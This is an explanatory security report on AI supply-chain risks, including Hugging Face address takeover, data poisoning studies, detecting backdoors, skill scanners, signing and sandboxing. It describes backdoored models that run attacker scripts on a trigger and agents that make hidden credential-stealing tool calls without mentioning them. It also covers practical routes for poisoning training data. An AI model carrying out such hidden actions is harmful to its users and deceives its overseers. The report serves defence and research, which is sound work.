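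Applications on Hugging Face have a similar weakness. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) explains that the site gives each application a web address consisting of its owner's name and its title, joined by a hyphen. Anna's application `photo-editor` would be at `anna-photo-editor`. If another user named `anna-photo` made an application called `editor`, it would normally have the same address, so Hugging Face adds random characters to tell them apart. But it adds none if Anna has already deleted her application. Any website that had embedded Anna's application would then show its visitors the other user's, from an official Hugging Face address. An attacker could take over the address this way without registering Anna's account name.

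An attacker with the owner's access token can replace a model without waiting for the owner to leave Hugging Face. JFrog found 524 Hugging Face tokens exposed in public software packages and other files in 2025, and 454 of them still worked, the highest share for any common type of token it found. Some tokens only allow reading files, so probably fewer than 454 would let an attacker change a model.

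### How flagged models spread

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a study of what happens to models after a scanner flags them. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as vulnerable in January 2026. They searched for the models' names in code on GitHub and in Hugging Face applications, and used the models' descriptions to trace other models derived from them.

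| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models derived from them by further training | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

People had downloaded one flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, more than 655,000 times. Its name appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 applications, and other developers had trained 24 new models from it. Only four of the 24 had moved to safetensors.

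Of the 419 derived models, 43 had warnings of their own. The true number may be higher, because Protect AI may not have scanned every derived model. But a warning on the original does not mean that the models derived from it contain the same malicious code. A developer who trains a model further usually loads the original and saves the new weights to a new file. Code hidden in the original pickle could run on the developer's machine, but it would not normally end up in the new file. A backdoor in the weights would be more likely to carry over.

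The study's title calls these models vulnerable, a much broader category than malicious. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories, so the flagged models made up at most about 1.2% of the total. That is roughly 30 times the share that Ali and Case confirmed as malicious. Many of the warnings probably concern harmless files in an unsafe format. The study does not describe any harm from the sentiment classifier. The flagged model with the most mentions was a tiny one that Hugging Face had made for testing software.

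A mention in code also doesn't prove that anybody runs the model. To get closer to actual use, Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They found 553 cases in which the code loaded a flagged model in a way that exposed the program to the problem in the warning.

In 533 of these, the danger was that code could run while the model loaded. In 272 cases, the programmer had used a loading function with no setting to prevent this, and in the other 261, the programmer had left out or disabled an available protection. The researchers also found 48 places where the programmer had explicitly allowed a model's own Python code to run.

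The figure of 261 probably overstates current exposure. It includes programs that load a PyTorch file without mentioning `weights_only`, and PyTorch has applied the restricted mode to such programs by default since version 2.6. Their exposure therefore depends on which version is installed. The researchers did not test this because they did not run the code.

None of the recurring patterns identified in the code included a check of the model's origin or hash. Some programs had conditions for loading a model, but these only selected which model to use or checked whether the computer already had a copy.

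Nguyen and colleagues propose showing warnings when programs download models. Many libraries rely on the same few Hugging Face download functions, so a warning there would reach developers who never look at a model's web page. Those developers would also see the scanners' false alarms, and most would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

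## Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's weights through *data poisoning*, which means adding training examples that teach the model how to respond to a trigger. The developer trains on those examples and publishes the model without knowing about the backdoor.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this attack until then. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data.

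The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger `<SUDO>`. Anthropic says each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. An attacker could put such a trigger on a website to make a model useless there. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it in a freshly trained model, whereas many other behaviours show up reliably only after further training.

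The researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for random text. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The larger models were also trained on far more clean text, because the researchers used a standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The last column of the table gives the number of 1,680-token documents that would make up 0.1% of the data, a share that earlier research had assumed an attacker could control.

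| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have required about 22 times as many as the smallest. Collecting more data therefore does not dilute the attack, and a bigger crawl gives the attacker more places to plant documents. The attacker also does not need to know how big the dataset will be.

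Anthropic plays down how much this helps attackers. It argues that their main difficulty was always getting any material into a training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. But in a side experiment, Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same training step, so 250 scattered documents may well be more effective than one very long page.

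The finding applies to hidden triggers, and other kinds of damage follow a different pattern. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how corrupted text lowers a model's general quality and finds that the loss grows with the corrupted share of the data, roughly as a power law.

Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models. The researchers also tested two other attacks. One made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. The other made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The researchers planted this behaviour during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general model into an assistant, and raising the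 number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But this attack requires access to fine-tuning data, which developers usually control much more closely than web text.

The team did not test whether a backdoor introduced during pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the safety training that follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, which suggested that some backdoors might wear off.

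### From gibberish to commands

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a much more harmful behaviour would survive later training on clean data. They trained three models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works in a command shell, training it on examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then practice tasks with rewards.

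The planted rule was to download and run a script from the attacker's address whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". Such a path could appear naturally on a computer at Anthropic, so the attacker would not have to plant the trigger after the model's release. The attacker could also change the script at any time, as the attackers behind ClawHavoc could.

The backdoor survived in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, where it worked for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. A request counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so these figures are less alarming than they look. The researchers defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

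The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and gave the command. Others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. At the largest size, the imitated conversations had a success rate of only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding but doesn't correct a false claim the model has learned. The prose documents are also harder to filter out because they look like other technical writing.

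A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, reaching 10.5% at the largest size. The team also tried smaller doses with that trigger. The agent issued the command at least once for 1.4% of requests when 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, were poisoned, and for 0.8% when 0.01% of the data was poisoned. Each result comes from a single training run, so the higher rate at the smaller dose is probably due to chance.

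The 2,500 documents were far less effective than the 250 longer ones in the gibberish experiment, even though they contained slightly more tokens, about 500,000 in total. Because the dataset stayed the same size, lowering the share of poisoned documents also lowered their number, so the experiment cannot show which of the two matters for an agent. It does show that later training on clean data is not guaranteed to remove the effects of poisoning.

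*SilentCall* (2026) plants a similar backdoor during fine-tuning. Its training examples come in pairs that are identical except that one has a 2026 date and an extra tool call that sends out credentials. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the resulting agents made the hidden call in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their replies. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model could carry out this attack, but someone who can only post on the web could not.

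### Getting material into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways for an outsider to place material in a known dataset.

The first attack uses expired web domains. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. They bought several expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own machines, altering 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, made a model misidentify a chosen picture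 60% of the time.

The second way to poison training data is to edit Wikipedia just before it is copied. Developers train on official snapshots of the encyclopedia, and at the time of the study Wikipedia began making one on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying software went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Editors might remove a malicious edit soon afterwards, but the snapshot would keep it. The researchers made no edits themselves, but they estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, although limits on how fast one person can edit would probably prevent anything on that scale.

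The maintainers of six of the ten datasets responded by publishing a hash of every image, so that users can discard any picture that has changed. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the downloading tool that most people used. An attacker can still use expired domains where a list has no hashes or a user leaves the check off, and three datasets released after the warning had no hashes. Discarding every changed image also loses a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Most of the rest had presumably only changed size or format.

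For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that moderators could remove vandalism first. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the procedure.

#### Comment sections

A newer method, posting comments on other people's web pages, requires neither a purchase nor good timing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how often such comments would end up in training data. They took pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, replaced the existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through a published cleaning process. They did not post anything on live sites.

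Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of pages would yield a poisoned document. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, and the researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which automated spam could easily do.

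Even 6,300 comments may not be enough for a backdoor, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment were many times longer. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims. For the agent backdoor, the 0.1% dose was about 500,000 documents. At the same rate of inclusion, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many included.

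Online advertisements turned out to be a dead end, because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted comments change what a model prefers, for instance Citroën over Renault. At a dose of 0.1%, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the effect, which is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for agents, though the two experiments differ in many respects. One possible reason is that clean fine-tuning gives a model practice at answering ordinary questions but never includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct the hidden rule.

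Developers could strip comments from pages before training, or compare copies of a page from different dates and distrust recently added text. Site owners could require a login to post. Filtering by content is harder because a model can learn to respond to a trigger that never appeared in its training data, as happened in work cited by Souly and colleagues.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

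None of these studies documents an outsider changing a model in public use by poisoning its data. Souly and colleagues came closest when they planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, but that produced a private copy that nobody else used. Harmful material does reach deployed models by accident, as the abuse images in LAION-5B did, so an attacker could use the same route.

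Carlini and colleagues searched for actual attempts to use expired domains by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one match in one dataset and none in LAION-400M. The match belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

The same search shows that a changed file is very weak evidence of an attack. By August 2022, 183 million of the images in LAION-400M had changed, and about three-quarters of the domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers looked at a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

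The search covered two image datasets and one method, and it ended in 2022. It could not have found poisoned text, such as comment spam aimed at language models. The lack of known victims is also less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. By contrast, processor load helped expose the miner in the Ultralytics library.

### What can detect a learned backdoor

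Malware scanners look for malicious code, so they miss a learned backdoor, which consists only of slightly different weights. Checking the model's signature doesn't help either, because it only confirms that the developer released the model.

Ordinary testing also fails, because a tester would have to guess the trigger to see the malicious behavior. In the agent study, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks before the clean training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of shell tasks.

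Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. It relies on three tendencies of backdoored models:

- They memorise their poisoned examples unusually well. Prompted with nothing but the formatting marks of a chat, they often recite fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
- When the trigger appears, they concentrate on it and largely ignore the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much more predictable.
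- They often respond to part of a trigger, so the scanner does not have to find the exact string.

The scanner collects recited fragments, tests them for these signs and ranks the most likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in five, which would be unworkable on a registry that gains more than a million models a year.

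Microsoft says that the scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It was less effective on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies. The gibberish backdoor would probably also be harder to detect, because its trigger makes the output less predictable. Microsoft planted its test backdoors by fine-tuning, so the results may not apply to models poisoned during pretraining.

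A trigger can also be a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step, recitation, on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to Harry Potter.

Other researchers read the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two small models. Khilar then trained models to defeat the method. The trigger still left a mark in their weights, but the rule for picking it out no longer worked. An earlier weight-based method needed examples of backdoored models for comparison. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), it scored 0.72 on a scale where guessing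 gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

An attacker may be able to evade a backdoor detector without knowing which one the defender uses. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that detectors with high scores on standard tests did much worse when the attacker had trained the backdoor either more or less intensively than usual.

A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates than to find in advance. In laboratory models with known backdoors, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected when it was about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99 on the same scale. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly accurate detection of triggers that made models switch language, but warns that the internal features that respond to a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so suppressing them may not stop it. Defenders can also monitor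 an agent's actions without examining the model's internals, and this caught the hidden tool calls in *SilentCall*. Hu and colleagues likewise consider it more practical to check commands before they run than to try to guarantee clean data.

### Conjunctive poisoning

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) uses the word "poisoning" for a different attack, in which the training data and the weights stay clean. The attacker alters two files that people often download with a model: a wrapper, a script that prepares prompts and formats answers, and a metadata file, which holds settings. The attacker then uploads the bundle to a site such as Hugging Face.

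The wrapper contains innocent-looking text as a marker. The metadata file stores fingerprints of the marker and of the wrapper itself. When the application runs, the wrapper recalculates both fingerprints and compares them with the stored ones. If both match, it changes the model's answer before the user sees it, for example by adding a sentence at the top. Otherwise it passes the answer on unchanged. The attack is "conjunctive" because neither file does anything without the other, so a scanner that examines them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

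The experiment used fifteen language and image models. Testing that many adds little, because the script edits the text after the model has finished and would work the same way with any model.

The design has a practical weakness because the attacker must supply a secret key through the settings of the machine where the application runs. Computing the marker's fingerprint requires this key, which the attacker keeps out of the published files, so the hidden behaviour stays off for anyone who only downloads the bundle. An attacker who can already change settings on the victim's machine may have simpler options.

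Arif and colleagues also list their attack as undetectable before use and data poisoning as detectable, but research on learned backdoors suggests nearly the reverse. A reviewer who reads the wrapper can see that it computes fingerprints and sometimes rewrites answers, even without knowing the key. Nobody can find a learned backdoor's rule by reading the model's weights in that way.

Their more useful observation is that organisations verify weights and programs but often leave the scripts and settings around them unchecked. They propose software called TIF-BAH, which checks those scripts and settings for changes and records how they behaved with each answer. Like pinning, this would presumably help when a stranger re-uploads an altered copy of a known model, but much less when the original publisher is the attacker.

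## What scanning, signing and restricted permissions can stop

A check for changed files, such as the one Arif and colleagues propose, can show that a component is the one its author published. That component could still be harmful. Scanners are meant to detect harmful components, but if they miss one, the damage it could do depends on its permissions.

### How well scanners recognise malicious skills

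*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine scanners, in twelve configurations, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Attackers had published 703 of the malicious skills on ClawHub, and 27 came from the scanners' test suites. The researchers generated the other 3,214 with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model modified not to refuse. They ran each generated skill in a sandboxed agent and kept it only if the attack took effect or, for attacks made purely of instructions, if the agent noticed and refused it. The harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub.

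| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | False alarms among 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with a language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
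| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

In this table, the three scanners that caught the most attacks also raised the most false alarms. A language model can read a skill's instructions and scripts together and infer what the skill is for, but many legitimate skills also install helper programs, run shell commands or ask for access tokens. Rule-based scanners look for explicit signs of malware, so they may miss an attack written as a plausible setup step.

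VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags harmless skills. ClawHub already blocks skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious, so few such skills could have been in the harmless set.

According to the paper's abstract, the best scanner "collapses" on prompt injection, but the results contradict this. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the skills whose attack was only in the instructions. The other scanners did have this weakness. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions, and Cisco's rules caught only 18.7% of attacks in instructions.

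VirusTotal's detection rate rises from 21.6% to 87.9% when only the 703 skills from real attacks are counted. Most of these skills came from the same few campaigns and told the user or agent to install malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that did this, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. Guo and colleagues found the real skills through public reports, so antivirus companies had probably had time to learn about the malware. A scanner's detection rate on past attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will detect a new method.

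*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a scanner can detect without a language model. The scanner looks for dangerous commands, disguised data, unusual combinations of software libraries, and code that reads a credential and then sends something over the network. The researchers ran it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones they made themselves, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. It caught 62.4% of the malicious skills, and its published precision implies that it also flagged about 96 of the harmless ones, or roughly 5%.

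The scanner's detection rate varied widely by type of attack. It caught 26 of 28 skills that sent data out but none of the 11 that deleted or damaged the user's files, because a malicious script can delete a folder with the same command as a legitimate clean-up tool. It caught 5 of 12 prompt injections and 8 of 29 skills that fetched and ran a remote script, the method ClawHavoc used. The samples are small, but the failure to detect file damage and deletion has a clear cause and would probably recur.

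Chen and colleagues then scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414 (1.75%). Most of the highest-scoring skills they inspected were legitimate security tools. They call 1.75% a lower bound on risky content because they did not scan the skills' scripts, but it is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious.

They propose running a fast scanner of this kind first and sending a language model only the roughly 2% of skills that the scanner cannot clearly classify. They expect this to cut costs about fiftyfold. However, the language model would not check attacks that the scanner scored as safe, which made up more than a third of all attacks at the tested threshold.

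#### A company scans its own skills

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2 November 2026) reports a small field test in which the company Workloft ran SkillSpector, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, with the scanner's optional language model switched off. The scan produced 276 findings of high or critical severity, not counting 5,174 from a single rule triggered by bundled software packages.

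The company read all 276 findings and found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate and the other 269 were false. The scanner correctly flagged, for example, two older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. It wrongly flagged some skills that quoted a typical prompt injection in order to tell the agent to ignore it. It also flagged the company's own security hooks because they contained the credential patterns they were meant to block.

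Workloft then planted ten malicious skills, and a gate that blocked anything with a high or critical finding stopped nine. The gate would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. SkillSpector's default rule, which blocks only items above a certain total score, would have let four of the ten through. Ten attacks written by the company that tested them are too few to give a reliable detection rate. Alfred and Bob suspect that one of the nine, a plain-English request to send data out, would have passed if it had not named a particular file.

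### How a low base rate makes most alarms false

Sentry's scanner has a 98.4% detection rate and a 23.4% false-alarm rate. Because malicious skills are rare, nearly all its alarms in normal use would be false.

Suppose that a registry has 100,000 skills and that 0.16% of them are malicious, the share Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed on two community sites. The scanner would flag about 157 of the 160 malicious skills and about 23,400 of the 99,840 harmless ones, so only one flagged skill in 150 would be malicious. At ten minutes per flagged skill, reviewing them all would take nearly 4,000 hours.

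The general formula is:

```
share of alarms that are correct = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

d = share of malicious skills that the scanner catches
f = share of harmless skills that it flags by mistake
p = share of all skills that are malicious
```

If the share of malicious skills, `p`, were 11.9%, as Koi found on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc outbreak, more than a third of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. At the usual low share, raising the detection rate, `d`, from 98.4% to 100% would hardly help. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate, `f`, would have to fall to about 0.16%, roughly the share of skills that are malicious.

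The calculation assumes that the scanner would perform as well on ordinary skills as on the benchmark. The benchmark's harmless skills were the most popular ones, and the scanner might flag little-known skills more or less often, but only a very large difference would change the result. A registry can use such a scanner to decide which skills a person should read first, but blocking every flagged skill would remove almost a quarter of the harmless ones.

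#### When a malicious skill gets past the scanner

The agent's model may refuse to follow a malicious skill that a scanner has missed. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills in an isolated container that held fake credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the credentials in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236, though the two models received different sets of skills.

Other tests were less encouraging. Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* reports that adversarial skills got past agents' defences in 11.6% to 33.5% of tests by Qu, Liu and colleagues. It also cites an August 2026 study by Yang, Fu and colleagues, in which the agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 1.99% of 5,629 runs. Results vary so much between models and attacks that an organisation cannot safely rely on the model's judgement.

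### What a signature proves

To sign a file, the publisher computes its hash and combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. A valid signature therefore proves that somebody who controlled the key signed exactly this file, but not that this person was the key's rightful owner or that the file is safe.

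The user also has to know whose signature to expect. The developer who uploaded postmark-mcp could have signed every version under their own name, and every signature would have been valid. A signature check would have stopped the package only if the installation tool had required a signature from Postmark.

The *Security Reference* for Animus, a small project that distributes plugins through GitHub, describes an installer that does require a particular signer. Before it installs a downloaded plugin, it checks that the signer's certificate names a trusted publisher and that GitHub's build service confirmed this identity. The publisher has no permanent signing key to steal, so an attacker would have to take over the publisher's build workflow.

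A build record documents how a release was made. It typically includes the source commit, the workflow that built the package and the hash of the result, and the build service signs the record. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) draws on SLSA, a framework that grades software by the strength of this evidence. Build records helped investigators after the Ultralytics attack but did not prevent it.

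#### Signing a model

A model usually consists of many files, including weights, settings and sometimes Python code. A signing tool computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. This catches a stranger who replaces a settings file but not the weights, if the manifest includes the settings file and the software rejects any file not listed.

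A signature of this kind also protects users when a stranger takes over an abandoned Hugging Face name, because the stranger cannot sign as the original author. The program would stop with an error, as it would with pinning, but checking the signer's identity still lets the real author publish new versions, which pinning does not.

Nobody can easily verify a model's training history in the same way. A developer can sign a statement that certain data and code produced the weights, but a customer has to trust it. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of guidance from eight countries' security agencies, recommends "reproducible builds", in which the user rebuilds a model from its components and compares checksums. This comparison would usually fail even without tampering, because repeating the training produces different weights.

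#### An honest signature on a bad component

A valid signature and an accurate build record don't show that a model or plugin is safe. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on 250 poisoned web pages and signs the result, customers who check both will still install the backdoor. A plugin whose honest author made a dangerous mistake would also pass these checks. The agencies acknowledge in their guidance that verification "does not include any modifications made to the data prior to publishing".

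Such a signature still prevents the publisher from plausibly denying the release and helps investigators identify everyone who received it. But customers who treat it as a safety certificate may check the component less carefully than they would an unsigned one.

#### How far signing has spread

As Nesbitt's scan showed, most Python projects that publish from GitHub have not yet adopted Trusted Publishing, which PyPI's build records rely on. Signing is even less established for agents' add-ons. Even Bhardwaj's own tool for securing skills does not create signatures yet and only reserves space for them.

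For connectors, Sharif's *MCPS* proposes that servers sign their messages and tool definitions so that an agent can detect altered descriptions. The proposal is a first draft and not an accepted standard. Signing would not stop an attacker who runs the server, because they could sign a malicious description.

### What a harmful component can still do

Restricted permissions limit the damage from an attack even if nobody identifies it. An organisation can restrict the whole agent, require each component to declare the permissions it needs, or give each component its own credentials.

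#### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program. If a malicious skill leads the model to try to delete a folder outside those limits, the operating system blocks the command. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can run with permission only to read files, or with permission to change files in the current project.

Vaughan explains that Codex applies these limits to a session, so every plugin in the session inherits them. An engineer who allows network access for a deployment plugin therefore allows it for a text formatter too. Vaughan recommends running untrusted plugins in a separate session, which protects the trusted ones but prevents the agent from using both kinds together.

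A strict sandbox also blocks useful work. A coding agent without network access can't install packages or read current documentation, and about a third of the skills ESET analysed communicate over the internet. When Chen and colleagues ran Gemini in a container without network access, 30 of the 266 runs failed for that reason. An organisation can allow a short list of addresses instead, but the ClawHavoc attackers hosted malware on GitHub, which a software company would almost certainly put on the list.

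In the experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, taking away the agent's shell stopped most of the planted commands, which is some evidence that limiting what an agent can do helps. But the experiment tested one narrow restriction against one kind of attack, so it does not show how well a full sandbox would work. Vaughan argues that Codex's sandbox blocks destructive commands regardless of what the model outputs, but this describes the sandbox's design, not a test result.

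#### Declared capabilities

A phone app has to ask before it uses the camera. A skill could similarly declare that it needs to read files but not change them or use the network, and the agent could enforce those limits. Today the open skill format has only the experimental `allowed-tools` field, which some hosts ignore.

Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, compares the access a skill declares with what its code could do. For each resource, it distinguishes four levels of access: none, read, write and administrator. Bhardwaj proves that a skill the tool reports as safe can't exceed its declared access, as long as the skill's real behaviour fits his mathematical model. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, the tool raised no false alarms and, judging by its published score, caught about 250 of the malicious ones.

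That result is less impressive than it looks, because Bhardwaj assembled the benchmark himself and reports that the part of the tool that follows information through a skill found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. The detection score is therefore mostly evidence for pattern matching.

A permission declaration also can't show whether a component will misuse the access it requests. A mail connector has to read and send mail, so postmark-mcp could have declared exactly what it needed and still copied every message to its developer. Users may approve whatever access a component requests just to get it working.

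#### Separate credentials

An agent often has access to all of its user's passwords and keys. If each component has its own credential for only one service, an attacker who compromises that component can reach much less. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin developers to request only the access they need. LiteLLM separated its publishing credentials in a similar way after it was attacked.

The main drawback of separation is inconvenience, because somebody has to create, limit and renew each credential. Separation also doesn't protect the data a component legitimately handles.

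#### Applying the defences to known attacks

The table applies the three defences to attacks from earlier sections. Most entries are judgements about what each defence would have done.

| Attack | Scanning | Signature check | Restricted permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites | Often works, although two later copies got past ClawHub's scanners | No help, since the attackers were the publishers | Stop the agent from running the command, but not the user |
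| postmark-mcp | Koi's software flagged the new version | Works only if the user requires Postmark's signature | Little help, because the tool had to send email |
| Ultralytics' last two malicious releases | Might work once researchers had described the earlier ones | A required build record would have stopped both | Blocking network access would have kept the stolen data in |
| AIR's landing-page skill | Failed with the scanners AIR tried | No help, since nobody changed the skill | Work if the agent cannot run downloaded scripts, but this also blocks the genuine installation |
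| A backdoor in a model's weights | Malware scanners cannot see it | No help if the original developer signs the model | Limit the damage to what the agent can access |
| money-radar's paid recommendations | Little help, because the skill contains no malware | No help | Little help, because the skill only reads a web page and gives advice |

### What the Agent Plugins standard requires

On 6 August 2026, AWS, Anysphere (which makes Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, an open standard for packaging skills and MCP servers. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Developers can now package a plugin once for several agents.

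The Agent Plugins specification requires an agent loading files from a plugin to refuse any path that leads outside the plugin's folder. Connections to remote servers must be encrypted. The entry that starts a local server must name a single program and list its arguments separately, instead of giving a line of text for a shell to interpret. This last rule resembles the change that worked in the shell experiment, but it applies only to starting the server, and the agent may still use a shell for the commands in a skill.

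Plugins must not contain passwords or other secrets in their server settings, and they can't ask the agent to insert the user's key into a connection request. Upstash's *Agent Plugins Explained* says the company had let some users connect with such keys, but switched its portable plugin to OAuth because of these rules. With OAuth, users log in and the agent receives a token. This is safer than a key in a shared file, but less convenient for users who already had a key set up.

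The standard's rules about file paths "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", so once a plugin's server has started, it can open any file its user can open. An agent may also pass its own environment variables to the server, including any API keys they contain. The agent must keep a plugin's data folder when it updates the plugin, so malicious code that an old version left there could survive an update meant to remove it.

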